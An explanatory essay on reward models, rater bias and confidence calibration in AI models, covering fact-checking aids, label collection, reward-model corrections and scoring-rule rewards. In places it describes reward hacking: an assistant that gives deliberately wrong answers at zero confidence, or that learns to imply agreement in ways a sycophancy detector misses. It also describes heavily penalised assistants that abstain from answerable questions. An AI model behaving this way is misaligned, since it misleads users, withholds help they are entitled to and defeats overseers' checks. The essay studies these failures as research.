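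An expert can often spot an error without looking anything up. But experts cost more, and each one covers a narrow range of subjects.

Tools that make checking quicker can help people who aren't experts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's assistant. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

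The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

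The researchers then tried ten ways of helping raters with the doubtful sentences. When raters saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, so raters with this help got about 85% of the doubtful sentences right. Practice may explain part of the gain, because raters improved over time and the unaided raters had worked in an earlier round.

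Quotations give raters something to check, rather than another confident opinion to follow, as a verdict with an explanation does. But even quotations stopped helping as raters gained experience, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm. A company would therefore need to keep testing its tools after introducing them. Jain and colleagues also cite work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises AI answers. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

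### Changing how labels are collected

If a company asks raters about accuracy and preference separately, it can record that they enjoy plain prose without treating this as evidence that an answer is correct. But tone can still distort the accuracy ratings, as it did when Hosking and colleagues had raters mark factual errors as a separate task. The company could also show accuracy raters only a list of bare claims, such as "Grazia Deledda was the first woman to win". This requires an extra round of labelling, and the raters can miss that an answer misleads by leaving something out.

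If raters will see a suggested label, the company can have them record their own label first. The Delphi method uses the same order, as do Steblay and colleagues' recommendations for police lineups. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues review found that making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order with 12 people who had teaching experience. They scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Given a planted error and a sound score, participants agreed more with the sound score about 77% of the time. Where the AI's scores were unchanged, its help reduced participants' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

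That improvement is less certain than it looks. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, so experts who moved towards the AI may also have moved towards the reference. No comparison group scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's comments. The researchers had also kept only planted errors that people could verify from the video. But because they had recorded the experts' first scores, they could measure how far the AI moved each expert, which would have been impossible with a single label.

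Recording the first label doesn't reduce the influence of the answers' tone, because raters read the answers before choosing. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models favour agreement more when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share any mistake in it. If so, having other people rate the replies would weaken the effect, but nobody has tested this.

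A company can remove differences in tone by having a language model rewrite every answer in the same neutral style before raters see it. The two Nobel answers would become "Selma Lagerlöf, in 1909" and "Grazia Deledda, in 1926", and raters could no longer choose the one that sounded firmer. But the rewrite deletes every hedge, including honest ones, so raters would also lose the fair warning that hedges gave in *Wrong with Confidence*.

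A reward model trained only on neutral answers has no labels about hedges to learn from, yet the assistant will go on writing in its own style. How the reward model scores that style will depend on what it learned from ordinary text. The company could also neutralise the assistant's answers before the reward model scores them, but training would then neither encourage nor discourage hedges, including the ones users need.

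Another option is to make the tone accurate. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate how sure an answer sounds to readers and correct that figure using questions with known answers:

corrected confidence = σ(w × log-odds of perceived confidence + b)

The values of w and b come from fitting past confidence to past accuracy. With invented values of 0.5 and −0.3, an answer that sounds 90% sure should instead sound 69% sure. The system looks up hedges rated at about that level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. In tests on five language models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. However, the ratings came from language models, and people may read the same phrase differently. The method also edits finished answers, so a company that wanted to use it before labelling would still have to find out whether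 raters mark the hedged ones down.

### Correcting the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers to retrain reward models as well as to test them. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer and kept the original winner as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward model on these new pairs, along with some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep it from drifting.

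After the training, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had favored these two features no more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so a company that relied on that test would have missed both the gains and the losses.

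Using the same method for assertiveness would be risky. The assertive answer would lose in every new pair, so the reward model could learn to penalize assertive wording even when the answer is right. The training data would also need pairs in which a right answer wins because it is assertive.

Leng and colleagues built training data of this kind for numerical confidence by making two copies of every answer, one with a high confidence number and one with a low number. They fine-tuned the reward model to score the high-confidence copy higher if the answer had won its original comparison, and the low-confidence copy higher if it had lost. For one Llama reward model, the share of losing answers whose high-confidence copy scored higher fell from 94% to 38%. For winning answers it fell from 97% to 64%, so the fine-tuned model favored the low-confidence copy for about a third of them.

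This method avoids the expense of new labels, but the "winning" answer is only the one that raters originally preferred. If they chose the Deledda answer because it sounded sure, the correction trains the reward model to reward high confidence in that answer. The researchers kept only pairs with a large gap between the two answers, which should remove many close calls but not the errors that most raters missed.

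Their other method leaves the reward model alone. During training, it removes the stated number from the assistant's answer, scores what is left, and compares that score with a recent average:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the recent average score is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 is adjusted to 1.9 if the assistant states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 is adjusted to 0.1 at 90% and 0.8 at 20%. The adjustment discourages high confidence in poor answers, but it changes linearly with the stated confidence, so the best choice is always 100% or 0%, even for an assistant with a 60% chance of being right.

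Both methods reduced overconfidence without much loss of accuracy. On common-sense questions that Llama 3 8B answered without explaining its reasoning, calibration error was 17 points after ordinary RLHF, 12 with the retrained reward model and 5 with the adjusted reward. On professional questions, it fell only from 41 points to 38 with the retrained reward model and 33 with the adjusted reward. The model had mostly learned to state lower confidence overall, and its confidence scores were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUC between 0.49 and 0.58 on these two tests, where 0.5 is guessing.

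Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its activation, and computes the score from that. The researchers averaged the activations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain versions of the same answers, and scaled the result to get a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activation, h, of every new answer:

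corrected activation = h − α × (p · h) × p

The term p · h measures how much hedging the activation contains, and α sets how much of it to remove. Full removal (α = 1) reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. They still scored the plain version higher when they could identify the right answer, but now scored the hedged version higher when they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, stayed at 70.1%.

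To test stated confidence, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer and noted which label the reward model scored highest. They then measured how closely that label tracked whether the model could identify the right answer, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
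| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | about 0 |

A correction strength that doubled one model's score removed most of the useful signal from another, and a strength of 1.5 removed almost all of it from every model. A company would have to tune the correction for each reward model on questions with known answers. The method also failed on sycophancy, where it couldn't reduce agreement with users' mistakes without reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The researchers did not train an assistant on the corrected rewards, so we don't know how much of the improvement would reach users.

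### The smallest penalty

A company could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer has an unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large it must be to stop training from making the feature more common. In their Theorem 6, with β as the optimisation strength and e^(β × reward) as each answer's weight:

smallest penalty = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average weight with the feature ÷ average weight without it)

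If the formula gives a negative result, no penalty is needed. When all firm answers have one score and all hedged answers another, the result equals the reward tilt, so a tilt of 0.405 needs a penalty of 0.405. When scores vary within either group, the penalty depends on the optimisation strength. In the earlier example, where every firm answer scored 1 and a few hedged answers scored 3, the penalty is 0.83 at a strength of 1 and zero at a strength of 5, because strong optimisation already favours those few hedged answers.

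The penalty keeps the feature from increasing while changing the results of ordinary training less than the other methods do. But it only holds the feature at its starting level, so a model that already sounds too sure will still sound too sure after training.

The theorem is about agreement with false beliefs, so applying it requires a detector that can tell when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any real detector will make mistakes, and that an assistant might learn in training to exploit them by implying agreement in ways the detector misses. They point to earlier work in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy when used in picking the best of several answers, but they didn't train an assistant with their own version.

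A detector of firm wording would be fairly easy to build. Penalizing only the answers whose firm wording is unjustified is difficult, because it requires knowing how likely each answer is to be right.

### Scoring stated confidence against the truth

Where a company does know the right answers, it can skip the raters and reward the assistant for stating its confidence accurately. The squared error behind the Brier score does this. An assistant with a 60% chance of being right expects an error of 0.24 if it states 60%:

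0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

If the model states 95%, its expected error is 0.36. A *proper scoring rule* is one that always gives the best expected score for reporting one's actual confidence.

Used alone, this rule has a serious loophole. An assistant can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0%, and have no error at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by also paying for correct answers:

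reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the stated confidence matches the answer's probability p of being right, the answer scores p² on average. That is 0.36 at 60%, 0.09 at 30%, and 0 for a deliberate mistake, so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest average score.

Suppose each user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold, which is high for a drug dose and low for a pub quiz. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a suitable reward over all thresholds from 0% to 100% gives exactly the reward formula above. The assistant can state its confidence as one number and let each user decide whether it is high enough.

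The balance between the two parts matters. If the squared error counts double, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average, so the assistant does better by giving up. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to answer questions from a set of documents after removing some of the documents.

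| Reward | Accuracy: easy | Accuracy: medium | Accuracy: hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Squared error only | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Some of the lost answers became "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user might prefer to a bad guess. But on a set of hard maths problems, the same model trained with the doubled penalty got almost every question wrong, including the easier ones. On another maths set, the doubled penalty did no harm.

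A suitable balance can greatly improve calibration. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on similar document questions. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, their combined reward cut calibration error from 37 points to 3 and lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six sets of questions outside the training material, the error fell from 46 points to 21, so the model was still poorly calibrated there.

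Lee and Lee found similar limits in *RL-ARC* (October 2026). They trained three models on maths, then tested them on maths and on other reasoning and factual questions. In their own method, the assistant also states how confident it is in its reasoning. The reward falls if this confidence is high when the answer is wrong, or if it differs from the assistant's confidence in the answer when the answer is right. Each table cell gives accuracy on maths, then calibration error on the other questions.

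| Model | Correctness only | Damani and colleagues' reward | Lee and Lee's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 48 points | 66.0%, 22 points | 66.1%, 17 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 50 points | 54.8%, 20 points | 56.5%, 16 points |
| Llama-8B | 59.5%, 53 points | 52.1%, 28 points | 56.7%, 19 points |

The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to more than 7 points. Part of Lee and Lee's improvement may come from encouraging the assistant to understate its confidence. If both of the extra penalties had a weight of 1, an assistant with a 60% chance of being right would score highest by stating about 48% confidence. With weights of 0.1, it would state about 59%. The models were still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their stated confidence helps there, but it could make a well-calibrated assistant worse.

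Scoring rules work only where the company can check what is true. They suit questions about mathematics or prize winners better than legal advice or summaries of disputed topics, where raters would again have to judge correctness. These experiments also trained the assistant's numerical confidence rather than its tone, so it could still state 60% beneath a paragraph that sounds certain. *ConfTuner* (2025) has the same limit, because it uses a version of the squared error to fine-tune the model to pick the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right.

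### Overcorrection and the case for plain prose

Correcting for this effect can also make an assistant sound too unsure. Suppose a reward model scores firm answers 0.405 higher than hedged ones, and the company subtracts 0.81 from every firm answer to be safe. Hedged answers then score 0.405 higher. At a strength of 5, an assistant that started with an even mix will hedge 88% of the time, including on questions it almost always gets right. Users learn very little from hedges that appear on nearly every answer, and they discount right answers that carry one, as people did in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study.

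Correction has already gone too far with length. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the newer reward models that penalised long answers had been trained on data chosen to remove a preference for them. Extra caution can also reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that penalises overconfidence much more heavily than underconfidence. In theory, it gives the assistant no reason to answer wrongly, but accuracy on the easier questions in the hard maths set was 33%, compared with 53% when they rewarded correctness alone. Unstable training could explain some of that gap.

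One could also reasonably object that a preference for firm answers isn't a bias. Plain sentences are quicker to read, and a user who asks for a date may simply want the date. In Coyne's terms, raters who choose the plainer of two equally accurate answers may be representing the public correctly. A correction that makes the reward model score the two answers equally discards that preference. The objection is weaker when the assistant is guessing, because the user who likes the plain sentence doesn't know that it is a guess. A plain answer can also state its uncertainty, as in "Selma Lagerlöf, in 1909 (about 70% sure)". Gaertig and Simmons's work suggests that people accept uncertainty more readily in that form than as "I'm not sure".

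The ranking that Fein and colleagues propose for reward models, from plain right answers down to plain wrong ones with hedged answers in between, leaves room for both. The sizes of the gaps determine when the assistant should hedge. Call the bonus for being plain when right x, and the extra loss for being plain when wrong y. Hedging then pays whenever the chance of being right is below:

y ÷ (x + y)

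If x and y are equal, the assistant should hedge when it is less than 50% sure. If y is four times x, the threshold rises to 80%, and if y is 19 times x, to 95%. If a reward model scores firm wording higher even on wrong answers, y is negative and hedging never raises the score. A flat penalty on firmness that is larger than x makes the bonus negative, so hedging always raises the score. An assistant that is 70% sure of Lagerlöf would name her plainly under the 50% rule and add a hedge under the 80% rule. A company might reasonably choose the 50% rule for a quiz and the 80% rule for a student's essay.
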